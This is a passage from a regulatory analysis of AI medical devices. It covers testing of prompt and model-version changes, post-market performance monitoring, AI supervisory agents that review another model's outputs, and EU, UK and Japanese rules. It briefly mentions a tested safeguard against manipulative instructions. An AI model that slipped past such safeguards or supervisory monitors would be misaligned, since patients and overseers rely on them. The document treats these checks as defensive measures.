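| Guardrails: manufacturer, or supplier for built-in filters | A filter blocks a question about an overdose | Blocking a new attack without affecting genuine users | Adjusting a filter within limits | Removing the rule that refers chest pain to emergency care |
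| Tools: manufacturer or the tool's supplier | A dose calculator switches from pounds to kilograms | Moving the same calculator to a faster server | Replacing it with an equivalent one | Letting the chatbot order medication |
| Model version: supplier, or manufacturer choosing a new one | Any reply may change | Rarely | A newer version that passes the full set of tests | A new version that no plan covers |

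The last three columns are inferences from the general legal tests, because FDA has not settled how to classify these changes. A manufacturer without an authorised plan would have to apply those tests to each change in the PCCP column. The model-version entry is the least certain. The Fibresolve plan allowed a second neural network, but the manufacturer built that network itself and knew what it was adding.

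Under FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes to cleared devices, documentation is generally enough when a manufacturer makes a change solely to strengthen cybersecurity or to return the device to its cleared specification, and the change has no other significant effect. Restoring an authorised prompt after a bad edit would probably qualify.

For most other edits, the manufacturer can't tell which column applies until it has tested the change. It also has to test the parts together, because a new prompt that works well with one model version may work badly with the next.

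### How much prompts and versions affect medical performance

Changing the prompt can greatly change a model's error rate. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks during clinical decision support*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient descriptions that each contained one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. They gave these to six language models and counted how often the models accepted the invented detail and elaborated on it. Adding instructions designed to prevent this lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which largely removes randomness from word choice, had no significant effect.

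The new prompt improved results in that experiment, but a manufacturer that deleted similar instructions to shorten replies could presumably see an equally large decline.

Changes to the interface can also matter, because they may alter the text that reaches the model. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in ways that should not affect treatment, such as adding typing errors or extra spaces. The four models they tested became about 7 to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage their symptoms themselves.

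A new model version can perform better or worse than the one it replaces. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) built *HealthBench*, a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 32% and its later model o3 scored 60%, so a manufacturer that kept GPT-4o to avoid retesting would have missed a large improvement. But in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy on US medical licensing questions fell from about 87% to 82% between two versions released three months apart.

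All of these models are now old, and none of the experiments tested an authorised device, so the results can't be used to predict how a particular edit will affect a particular product. They still make it hard to justify releasing an edit untested because it looks minor.

### Testing a prompt edit

Suppose the chatbot's manufacturer rewords its prompt to make the questions easier to understand, and wants to show that the share of good advice has not fallen by more than three percentage points. Both versions of the chatbot answer the same cases, and each may answer a case differently from run to run.

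The number of cases needed is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (τ² + 2v ÷ r) ÷ m²

Here m is the margin (0.03) and r is the number of times each version answers each case. As before, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 1.282. The calculation assumes that the edit makes no difference on average.

τ describes how much the true effect of the edit varies between cases. It is a standard deviation, here 0.10, so the edit might typically raise or lower the chance of good advice by around ten points in an individual case even if the average stays the same. v is the average variance between runs of the same case, here 0.05 for each version. That would happen if the chatbot gave good advice half the time on a fifth of the cases and was completely consistent on the rest.

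| Runs per case, each version | Cases needed | Answers to grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,285 | 2,570 |
| 5 | 351 | 3,510 |
| 20 | 176 | 7,040 |

Running each case several times greatly reduces the number of cases needed but increases the total number of answers to grade. This is most useful when new cases are hard to produce and answers are easy to grade, such as when physicians write the cases and a validated AI grader does the scoring.

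If the manufacturer uses 351 cases with five runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.92 points. With a measured loss of 0.8 points, the 95% interval would extend to a loss of 2.6 and the edit would pass, but with a measured loss of 1.3 points, the interval would extend to 3.1 and the edit would fail.

Repeated runs cannot replace new cases, because they reduce only the second term in the bracket. No number of runs could bring the requirement below 117 cases. If the effect of the edit varied twice as much between cases (τ = 0.20), the test would need 526 cases even with 20 runs per case.

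A small test is also more likely to miss a rare problem. Suppose the new wording makes the chatbot fail whenever someone describes a relative's symptoms instead of their own, and one user in 200 does this. A random sample of 176 cases has a 41% chance of including none of these users. With 1,285 cases, the chance is about 0.2%. Even if the sample included some, the problem would lower average performance by at most half a percentage point, well within the margin. A separate test for dangerous errors is therefore needed alongside the test of average performance.

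### A sample plan entry for prompt edits

If FDA accepted prompt edits in a change control plan, the entry for this chatbot might look like the invented one below.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted range | Staff may reword questions, explanations and formatting, up to six times a year. They may not add or remove questions about symptoms, alter the emergency rules, or change the intended use. The model version and all other parts stay fixed. |
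| Locked test set | A contractor holds 4,000 cases that developers have never seen. It draws 513 at random for each edit, runs each version five times per case, and then retires those cases. |
| Acceptance criteria | The confidence interval must exclude a loss of three points or more in good advice, compared with both the original and the current version. Needless emergency referrals must not rise by three points or more. The new version must recommend emergency care in all of 3,000 separate stroke conversations. |
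| Release | The company updates the labelling and records the exact prompt, model version and settings. |
| Rollback | The company keeps the previous configuration ready to run and restores it within an hour of confirming a missed emergency that the edit may have caused. |

The entry uses 513 cases instead of 351 because the company may test six edits a year. Dividing the 2.5% error rate equally among the six tests gives each a stricter level of about 0.42%. The company would also have to replenish the pool, since six edits would use 3,078 cases.

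The stroke criterion is demanding. A device that misses one stroke conversation in 10,000 would still fail it about a quarter of the time.

The limits on wording are also strict. An edit that adds one new question about symptoms would fall outside this entry, even if it improves the chatbot.

These tests could also delay an urgent fix. The technology trade group CTA warned FDA in an earlier letter that rules designed for physical devices could undermine "rapid safety updates" to generative AI. The plan could let the manufacturer switch off a faulty function immediately and test its replacement before restoring the function. But even a temporary shutdown of an urgent-care chatbot may leave some people without advice.

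### When the supplier changes the model

The device manufacturer initiates prompt edits, but if the model runs on its developer's servers, the device could change before the manufacturer knows about it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) distinguishes intentional modifications from "passive-model evolution" and updates by the foundation model's developer.

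The most basic protection is version pinning. Vendors often offer a general model name, which they may redirect to a newer version, and dated versions that are meant to stay the same. A manufacturer that pins a dated version can test the next one before switching.

Pinning a model version works only while the supplier keeps that version running. Suppose a supplier gives 90 days' notice before retiring it, and the manufacturer needs 45 days to test the replacement and write a submission. FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time on hold, so the device would be without an authorised model for at least 45 days. To avoid that gap, the manufacturer needs longer notice, a plan that already covers the replacement, or a second authorised model. The retirement would also make rollback impossible, because the old prompt would have to run on a model it was never tested with.

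Hall Render advises companies to review their contractual and technical controls over versions, update notices, audit rights, incident response and contingency planning. A useful notice clause would cover changes to built-in filters, default settings and the supplier's servers as well as new versions. A small device company may have little power to negotiate such terms with a large supplier. It could instead run an open-weight model, whose weights can be downloaded, on its own servers. It would then control the version, but would have to maintain and secure the servers.

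A model's behavior can change even when its version is pinned. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described infrastructure faults that lowered the quality of some Claude models' replies in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, one of these faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A device manufacturer could not have detected the faults by checking the model's version number. Anthropic wrote that its own evaluations had not captured the decline users were reporting.

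Manufacturers can look for unannounced changes to a vendor's model by running the same test cases on a schedule. In October 2024, Innolitics asked FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch a cloud supplier changing a model unexpectedly.

How reliably nightly testing detects a drop in performance depends on the size of the drop and the number of cases. Suppose the chatbot answers 200 fixed cases each night, its normal score is well established, and the variance between runs is 0.05. Chance alone would move the nightly score by about 1.6 points (one standard error). If the company set its alarm at a drop of three standard errors, or 4.7 points, it would get a false alarm about once every two years. The alarm would catch a real six-point drop on the first night 79% of the time, but a two-point drop only 4% of the time. Averaging the scores over two weeks and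 lowering the alarm to 1.3 points would raise the chance of catching the two-point drop to 96%, but patients might use the worse version for those two weeks.

Fixed cases suit the nightly run because new cases each night would add variation unrelated to changes in the system. But the run sends the same questions to the supplier's servers hundreds of times a year, so the company should not use its locked test set for it. An alarm shows only that something has changed on those 200 cases, so the company would need to test the device on fresh cases before deciding whether to keep it running.

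### FDA's questions on changes, and the responses

In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA asks how to regulate these changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options, from documentation within the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before a change takes effect, with change control plans as one mechanism for anticipated changes. FDA asks in Question 22 which changes manufacturers can handle within the quality system, and in Question 24 about changes by the model's supplier. According to Covington, FDA also asks what contractual arrangements and technical controls would help manufacturers detect and respond to supplier changes.

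FDA suggests using the premarket test results as a baseline. After a change to the prompt, model or another part, the manufacturer would repeat the benchmarks and compare the scores. This is more practical than repeating clinical studies for each edit. However, if benchmarks alone couldn't show that the original device worked with real users, they can't fully show that the changed one does. A change to how the chatbot questions patients may need new tests with people, but a change to a dose calculator probably would not.

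The paper also acknowledges that manufacturers may be unable to specify future changes fully in advance, which is a problem because a change control plan normally lists specific modifications. A manufacturer cannot describe a foundation model that its supplier has not built yet. It could instead specify the tests that any replacement must pass, which might be enough if the device's task is narrow and the tests are thorough. With an open-ended chatbot, however, a new model could introduce a kind of error that nobody anticipated when writing the plan's tests.

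The public comments on these questions partly reflect who would bear the cost. Healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, according to Healthcare Dive's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). That position doesn't settle how a device manufacturer and its model supplier should divide the responsibility. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents both kinds of company, objects to abrupt jumps in requirements. If applied to changes, that objection would favour light treatment of a formatting edit and closer scrutiny of a new model, but FDA would still have to decide which changes require a new submission.

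When FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI in real-world use, device companies urged it to rely on the existing controls in its quality-system regulation, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Patients, by contrast, called for stronger reporting after release, according to Healthcare Dive.

Lenz points out that the quality-system regulation requires verification after release when a manufacturer changes the design, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. She suggests the regulation may need updating. Until then, a manufacturer could write into its own procedures that any confirmed shift in a scheduled re-run counts as a design change, even if the supplier says nothing has changed. Existing rules would then require the manufacturer to investigate and retest the device.

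## Monitoring performance after release

Rerunning stored cases can show that a device has changed, but not that the patients have changed or that a hospital has bought a new scanner, because the stored cases stay the same. This kind of drift affects locked algorithms too, and detecting it requires monitoring the device in use.

### What each signal shows

A manufacturer can track inputs, such as patients' ages and scanner models, from the first day of use without knowing any diagnoses. A sudden change in these inputs is a reason to investigate, but it may be harmless. Performance can also fall while the inputs look the same, for example if doctors adopt a new definition of the disease.

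A device's outputs are quick to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 5% of patients have the disease. It will flag about 1,400 of every 10,000 patients. If its sensitivity falls to 80%, it will flag about 1,350, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A drop in prevalence from 5% to 4.4% would reduce the number of flagged patients by about the same amount, with no change in sensitivity or specificity.

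*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends tracking how often physicians override the algorithm. A rise in overrides may reveal a new kind of false alarm. But physicians override only the errors they notice, so a fall in overrides could mean either that the device has improved or that physicians have stopped checking it.

Only confirmed outcomes measure sensitivity directly, but they often arrive late, and treatment prompted by the device can alter them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes one substitute, in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and the monitoring system compares them with the device's results. According to the review, these labels also contain errors, and small errors matter a lot when disease is rare. If the language model finds every sick patient but also labels 2% of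 healthy patients as sick, then at 5% prevalence more than a quarter of the patients it labels as sick are healthy. Measured against those labels, a device with a true sensitivity of 90% would appear to have a sensitivity of about 68%.

In practice, monitoring often relies on informal feedback, retrospective audits and adverse event reports, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study in radiology.

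### How many patients it takes to find a decline

Suppose a device's sensitivity has fallen to 80%, and the manufacturer wants to show that it is below 90%. With a one-sided type I error of 2.5% and 90% power, the formula for a study against a performance goal gives 122 patients with the disease. To include that many at 5% prevalence, the manufacturer would need verified outcomes for about 2,440 patients. If sensitivity had fallen only to 85%, the manufacturer would need 438 patients with the disease, or 8,760 in total.

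These figures assume that the original sensitivity was exactly 90%, but premarket studies usually leave some uncertainty about it. In the IDx-DR trial, the confidence interval for sensitivity was more than nine percentage points wide.

A single test also has to be run at a particular time. If the manufacturer repeats it every month at the same significance level, false alarms accumulate, just as errors do over a series of updates. Sequential methods avoid this by accounting for the repeated checks.

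### A cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far results are worse than expected. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the usual formula:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

Here xᵢ is the latest result, μ₀ is the expected value and k is an allowance for small deviations. An alarm sounds when S passes a threshold. For continuous measurements, k is commonly set to half a standard deviation and the threshold to four standard deviations.

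For a detector with a sensitivity of 90%, let x be 1 for a missed case and 0 for a detected one, so that μ₀ is 0.10. With an allowance of about 0.043, and everything multiplied by seven to give whole numbers, each missed case adds 6 points, each detected case subtracts 1, and the total never goes below zero. The total tends to fall if the device misses fewer than one case in seven, and to rise if it misses more.

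The table shows how the chart performs if it starts at zero, counted in patients with confirmed disease:

| Alarm at | Average interval between false alarms | Average delay if sensitivity falls to 80% | Average delay if it falls to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 points | 430 cases | 46 cases | 98 cases |
| 30 points | 920 cases | 61 cases | 144 cases |
| 36 points | 1,900 cases | 75 cases | 197 cases |

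Raising the threshold by 6 points roughly doubles the time between false alarms but delays detection of the larger fall by only about 15 cases. This agrees with the theory in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), where the guaranteed time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold.

A hospital group that confirms ten cases a week and sets the alarm threshold at 30 would have a false alarm about every 21 months. It would detect a fall in sensitivity to 80% after six weeks on average, and in that time the device would miss about six more patients than it would have before the decline.

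Pooling data between hospitals reduces the number of cases needed to detect a fall in sensitivity that affects all of them. If sensitivity fell at 20 hospitals at once and each kept a separate chart, each chart would take an average of 61 cases to raise an alarm, and the device would miss about 122 extra patients across the 20 hospitals in that time. A pooled chart would take an average of 61 cases in total. However, it might not detect a problem at a single hospital, so a manufacturer would ideally keep both kinds.

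*KAISEN* (2026), which presents a system for auditing clinical risk models, reports a test in which researchers introduced an artificial shift into real monitoring data for 16 diseases, with three runs for each. With the threshold at four standard deviations, the most sensitive setting, the chart detected 41 of the 48 shifts but raised a false alarm about once in every ten monitoring periods. At eight standard deviations, it detected 38 and raised a false alarm about once in 52 periods.

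### Why nobody checks the missed cases

A CUSUM chart that tracks sensitivity needs a representative sample of patients with the disease. Hospitals seldom have one because doctors investigate far more of the patients whom a device flags than of those it does not flag, which causes verification bias.

A decline in a device's sensitivity can be hard to detect if doctors check the diagnosis less often in patients it didn't flag. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have the disease, and doctors check everyone the device flags and a tenth of the others. If true sensitivity is 90%, the device finds 450 patients and misses 50, of whom the doctors discover five. Measured sensitivity is then 450 out of 455, or 98.9%. If true sensitivity falls to 80%, the device finds 400 patients and the doctors discover ten of the 100 it missed, so measured sensitivity is 97.6%. The ten-point decline appears as a drop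 of little more than one point. If doctors checked only flagged patients, measured sensitivity would be 100% however bad the device became.

The problem is worst for autonomous software. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, an article on British practice, points out that auditing disagreements between radiologists and software is impossible once radiologists no longer read the images. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software classified as normal.

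Random selection removes the bias because the hospital can scale up the result. If it checks a random tenth of the cleared patients and finds ten with the disease, it can estimate that the device missed about 100. But in the example above, this means checking 865 people, and a result of ten missed cases is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 68% to 89%. The hospital would probably get a better estimate for the same effort by checking more of the patients whose scores were just below the alert threshold, as long as it recorded each patient's chance of selection.

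### Documented declines

Published figures showing an authorised device's accuracy before and after a decline are hard to find. The clearest numbers come from research models and general-purpose systems. For example, the error of one locked intensive-care model rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years of Boston records. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites Vela and colleagues, who found that performance degraded over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs. The datasets came from several fields, and according to the article, the 91% figure is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will get worse.

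The shortage of reported problems is weak evidence that devices hold up well, because few companies seem to be looking for them. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after release. They argue for methods that need few confirmed diagnoses but still control the error rate.

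### FDA's September 2025 request

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance encouraged manufacturers to plan how they would detect changes in performance, find the causes and correct them. Yoo and Bailey (2025) note in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that such a plan could support the original submission by showing how the company would control risks that premarket tests cannot.

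FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) then asked how companies and hospitals monitor devices in practice. The agency wrote that retrospective tests and static benchmarks "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked about six subjects:

- which measures people use, and over what period;
- their tools, and the balance between expert review and automated monitoring;
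- sources of data, and how to deal with gaps and errors in them;
- what triggers a closer investigation, and how to define and respond to a decline;
- how users' behaviour affects performance over time;
- barriers, incentives and patient privacy.

FDA was most interested in methods already in use at scale in clinics. It proposed no thresholds or sample sizes of its own.

According to MedTech Dive, FDA received more than 100 comments, including one from the Medical Device Manufacturers Association arguing that locked models may carry lower risk and not need monitoring after release. I find this unconvincing as a general rule, since a locked model cannot adapt when patients or scanners change. The American Hospital Association wanted FDA to require manufacturers to do the monitoring, with the amount depending on risk, because some hospitals, particularly rural ones, lack the staff to do it.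 Patient advocates asked FDA to count burdens such as extra visits and delays in care, which accuracy figures don't include.

Making manufacturers responsible for monitoring solves only part of the problem, because hospitals hold the confirmed diagnoses. A manufacturer can pool data from many hospitals, but unless sales contracts require the hospitals to share outcomes, it may be able to monitor only the device's inputs and outputs.

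### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before authorisation in return for more monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring list three methods that FDA suggests for the monitoring:

| Method | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
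| Repeating the premarket benchmarks against thresholds set in advance | A change in the device, including one by the model's supplier | A change in the patients or in how they use the device |
| Having clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs | New kinds of question, and errors that nobody anticipated | Rare errors, and harm that appears after the conversation ends |
| Watching for drift in patients, data or components | Sudden changes, quickly and in every case | Any effect on accuracy, unless outcomes are available |

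FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents", as quoted by Innolitics, could do some of this work. Such an agent would be an AI system that reviews another one's outputs. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is dangerous, and a supervisor catches 90% of dangerous replies but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a month with 10,000 single-reply conversations, it would flag about 101 replies, of which an average of 0.9 would be dangerous. Clinicians who read 101 randomly chosen conversations each month would find a dangerous reply about once in eight years. A supervisor could therefore make human review far more productive, but clinicians would still need to read some of the replies it passed, for the same reason that radiologists need to read some of the "normal" X-rays.

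At an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024, Innolitics proposed moving some of the work of testing a device from before launch to after it. The firm argues that a premarket study tests one version on one set of patients months before launch, whereas monitoring can detect failures that nobody predicted. A company could also pay for the later work out of revenue. Innolitics has a commercial interest, since it sells engineering and regulatory services to device makers, but its point about the limits of premarket studies is a good one. Some hospitals also like the general idea. 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association thinks detailed monitoring plans could streamline the clearance process.

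The main objection is that patients face an unknown risk while the data accumulate. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. A common error that doctors can confirm within days, such as a missed blockage on a brain scan, may show up after a few dozen cases. But an urgent-care chatbot might handle 10,000 conversations a month, of which only 50 involve stroke symptoms. It would then take five years to collect the 3,000 stroke conversations needed to show a failure rate below about one in 1,000. A manufacturer could simulate that many before launch without endangering anyone. So for rare and severe errors, monitoring seems a poor substitute for premarket testing.

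Companies may also fail to follow up after launch, when finding a problem could cost them revenue. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards "are still looser than they should be", and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. There appears to be no published completion rate for required postmarket studies of AI devices, so it is hard to know how far FDA could rely on companies' promises. The nearest evidence comes from Abulibdeh and colleagues, who found posted results for only 12 of the 34 AI devices they linked to a registered trial. FDA had not necessarily required those trials, and some may still have been running.

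Lenz writes that FDA suggested in earlier guidance that data collected after release could settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness. In her firm's experience, the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. It is now trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO. MedTech Dive reports that companies in the pilot collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation requirements. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

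FDA may also lack the legal power to enforce such an exchange. FDA states that the 2026 paper does not address whether its ideas fit within existing law, and Lenz thinks the postmarket ideas may need new powers. The agency can require a later study as a condition of premarket approval, but very few AI devices go through that process. It can order surveillance of other devices in some circumstances, such as when a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

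If FDA accepts the exchange, the authorisation should specify how many confirmed cases the manufacturer must collect, by what date, and what result would count as a failure. It should also lapse if the manufacturer does not provide the data. Otherwise, a company that collected nothing could keep selling its device on weaker evidence than its competitors had to provide.

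## What regulators outside the United States require

An FDA-authorised change plan has no legal force outside the United States, so a manufacturer that sells the same software in Paris, London and Tokyo has to satisfy each regulator separately. These regulators want broadly similar clinical evidence, and none of their general rules for AI devices sets a minimum sensitivity, sample size or non-inferiority margin. Regulators differ more in how they treat updates, and the European and British rules are still changing.

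### European Union

In the EU, private certification organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk medical devices, and no central agency authorises them. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR), software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs this assessment.

Article 61 of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires manufacturers to specify and justify the level of clinical evidence needed for the device and its intended purpose. EU guidance from 2020 divides the evidence for software into three parts. For a stroke detector, the manufacturer would show that a blocked artery on a scan indicates a stroke, that the software finds such blockages reliably, and that its results are clinically useful for the intended patients. If the manufacturer runs a clinical investigation, the investigation plan must justify the statistics and include a power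 calculation where applicable.

The AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), most AI devices that need a notified body count as high-risk under the Act, though this does not change their risk class under the MDR. Article 9 requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. This is the closest either law comes to a statistical rule, but it doesn't mention confidence intervals or type I error. Under a literal reading, a manufacturer could set a threshold of 85% sensitivity and pass by detecting 43 of 50 cases (86%), even though the 95% confidence interval would run from 73% to 94%. A notified body could still reject evidence this weak.

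Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the instructions for use must state the accuracy and how the manufacturer measured it. Manufacturers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training, as could happen in the earlier example, where warnings change which patients deteriorate.

Two provisions of the Act, as adopted in 2024, deal with planned changes:

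- Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.
- Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

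The exemption in Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act covers only systems that continue to learn, which may exclude a locked algorithm that its manufacturer retrains once a year. But that manufacturer can rely on Article 3(23), which excludes changes planned in the initial assessment from the definition of a substantial modification. Neither article specifies how to test the change.

The MDR as adopted in 2017 has no equivalent provision. A textbook chapter from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, argues that most device laws still appear to allow changes within an "envelope" that the conformity assessment covered, if the manufacturer keeps to its contract with the notified body. It adds that no device law allows a machine learning device to change beyond that envelope. A European manufacturer can therefore have something like an FDA change plan, but the plan depends more on what the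 individual notified body will accept.

The European Commission announced joint guidance on how the two laws apply together in *MDCG 2025-6* (2025). Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products* that the guidance covers risk, conformity assessment and predetermined changes. According to OpenRegulatory, manufacturers can use one quality system and one set of technical documents for both laws if they meet all the requirements of both.

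Industry groups wanted the EU AI Act's requirements to apply to medical devices only through device law. The European Parliament had proposed moving devices to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in that section, so the move would have removed most of the direct duties. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the final agreement of 7 May 2026 did not move devices. Industrial AI did receive an exemption, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026).

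Device manufacturers got an extra year, with the date for high-risk AI in medical devices moved to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Morgan Lewis expects reforms already under way to add AI requirements to the MDR or its guidance as well (*Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments*, 2026).

The Act exempts systems already on the market on that date unless their design later changes significantly. It is not obvious whether annual retraining would count as a significant change, so a manufacturer that retrains its device each year could lose the exemption.

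Neither law sets a separate clinical test for generative devices, but the MDR requires software to be designed for repeatability and reliability in line with its intended use. A manufacturer whose chatbot words its advice differently each time would presumably have to show that the advice itself stays the same. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models are separate from these device rules.

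### United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows EU rules. The regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and private "Approved Bodies" do the work of notified bodies. Manufacturers themselves certify Class I devices, which have the lowest risk.

The UK's 2002 medical device regulations do not provide for change control plans. On 8 May 2026, MHRA (2026) published draft amendments that would add them. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) explains that an Approved Body would have to approve the plan, after which the manufacturer could make the listed changes without full recertification. The firm expects the amendments to be adopted in December 2026 and to take effect in June 2027.

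The plans may be unavailable for a lot of software. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the draft provisions apply only to products that an Approved Body oversees. Latham & Watkins expect standalone medical software generally to remain in Class I. A Class I manufacturer doesn't need a plan to avoid recertification, because its product was never certified, but no outside body checks its tests before the first release or an update.

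The draft would also let manufacturers use US, Canadian or Australian authorisations to reach the British market faster from about 2028. If this covered versions updated under an FDA plan, Britain could be relying on test results that the FDA had not reviewed.

#### What the AI Airlock trials found

In the AI Airlock programme, MHRA and companies test regulatory approaches on real products. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products. MHRA concluded that performance thresholds should be clinically meaningful, because a statistically significant change may not matter to patients.

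Octopath, software that analyses tissue samples, illustrates problems with conventional thresholds. Its sensitivity was about 91%, above a 90% threshold, but varied noticeably from week to week. In the discussion, this was attributed to changes in the patients. But with 100 positive cases a week, chance alone would usually make the measured sensitivity vary between 85% and 97%.

The other problem was the reference standard. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), which the participating companies and NHS England wrote, reports that Octopath found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did. A chemical stain that marks such cells supported a high proportion of the extra detections. A study that used the pathologists' count as the truth would have scored these detections as errors. The company therefore proposed ranking biological evidence and patient outcomes above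 expert agreement, but MHRA has not adopted this as a rule.

The trials also tested generative products. TORTUS writes clinical notes from recorded consultations and has a safety system that removes invented content. This system cut the share of text passages that went beyond the product's intended scope from 2.2% to 0.3% in simulated consultations, a relative reduction of 86%, but only from 2.9% to 1.3% in real ones, a reduction of 55%. Another safeguard, against manipulative instructions, worked well in simulation but had little effect in real use, probably because users seldom typed such instructions.

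HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports MHRA guidance that certain products intended only to transcribe, summarise or draft letters for a clinician to review are not medical devices, so device law does not require clinical evidence for them.

#### A trial plan for replacing a language model

NHS England used the Airlock to write a change plan for Safe Summarisation, which uses a language model to summarise hospital notes. The plan covered changes to prompts, reference data, monitoring and the foundation model. In one test, the team replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

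The team first compared how the two models were built and trained. It rated the larger context window (how much text the model can take in at once) as low risk because the notes were far too short to fill either one. It was more cautious about the new model being less likely to refuse requests. The old model might have refused to extract passages about self-harm or overdoses, so the plan called for tests on such notes and clinical review of any newly extracted content.

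The team then ran the new version on two weeks of synthetic notes. To measure completeness, clinicians wrote questions that a good summary should answer. A language model answered each question twice, once from the notes and once from the summary, and software scored how similar the answers were in meaning. If the notes contained the answer and the summary did not, the score was zero.

To pass, the new version had to be significantly better on completeness and on groundedness (whether the notes support the summary), and not significantly worse on any other measure. A short clinical review also had to find no safety concerns, and the device's overall risk could not increase.

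The requirement for a significant improvement is demanding, but the rule for the other measures is much weaker, because failing to detect a decline does not show that there was none. The team used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of scores. With 100 summaries from each version, the gap must exceed about 19 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, so the share of summaries with an unacceptably low score could rise from 5% to 20% without the change being significant. With 1,000 summaries from each, the limit would be about six points. A non-inferiority test with a fixed margin would avoid this weakness.

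NHS England's plan was also more permissive than many experts would accept. At a February 2026 workshop, described in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, delegates thought that a plan might cover small prompt edits, but usually not a switch to another version of a foundation model. They also wanted plans to state when accumulated small changes require reassessment, which would address bio-creep more directly than testing each update separately. The workshop report is not MHRA policy.

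#### The national commission

The MHRA set up an independent commission on healthcare AI in 2025. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September, and the government has yet to respond. HTN reports that the commission wants clearer ways to authorise changes in advance, more regular performance reporting, and fines for companies that break the rules. The commission also suggests that some self-certified Class I software may need outside review before use.

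Another recommendation is staged authorisation, in which suitable hospitals would use a product under extra controls while collecting evidence for full approval. This would limit the number of patients exposed to an unproven device, but it would also slow data collection. If the hospitals confirmed ten cases of the disease a week, they would need about four months to collect the 171 cases needed in the earlier example with a 75% goal.

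### Japan, Canada, South Korea and China

Japan has had a legal scheme for planned changes, IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice), since 2020, two years before the US statute. After the authorities confirm a change plan, the manufacturer notifies them before each planned change instead of applying for a new approval. FDA receives no such notice, so Japan's regulator has a better record of which version is in use. IDATEN sets no common sample size or margin. Depending on the product, a first approval may need a clinical trial, or tests on stored data may be enough.

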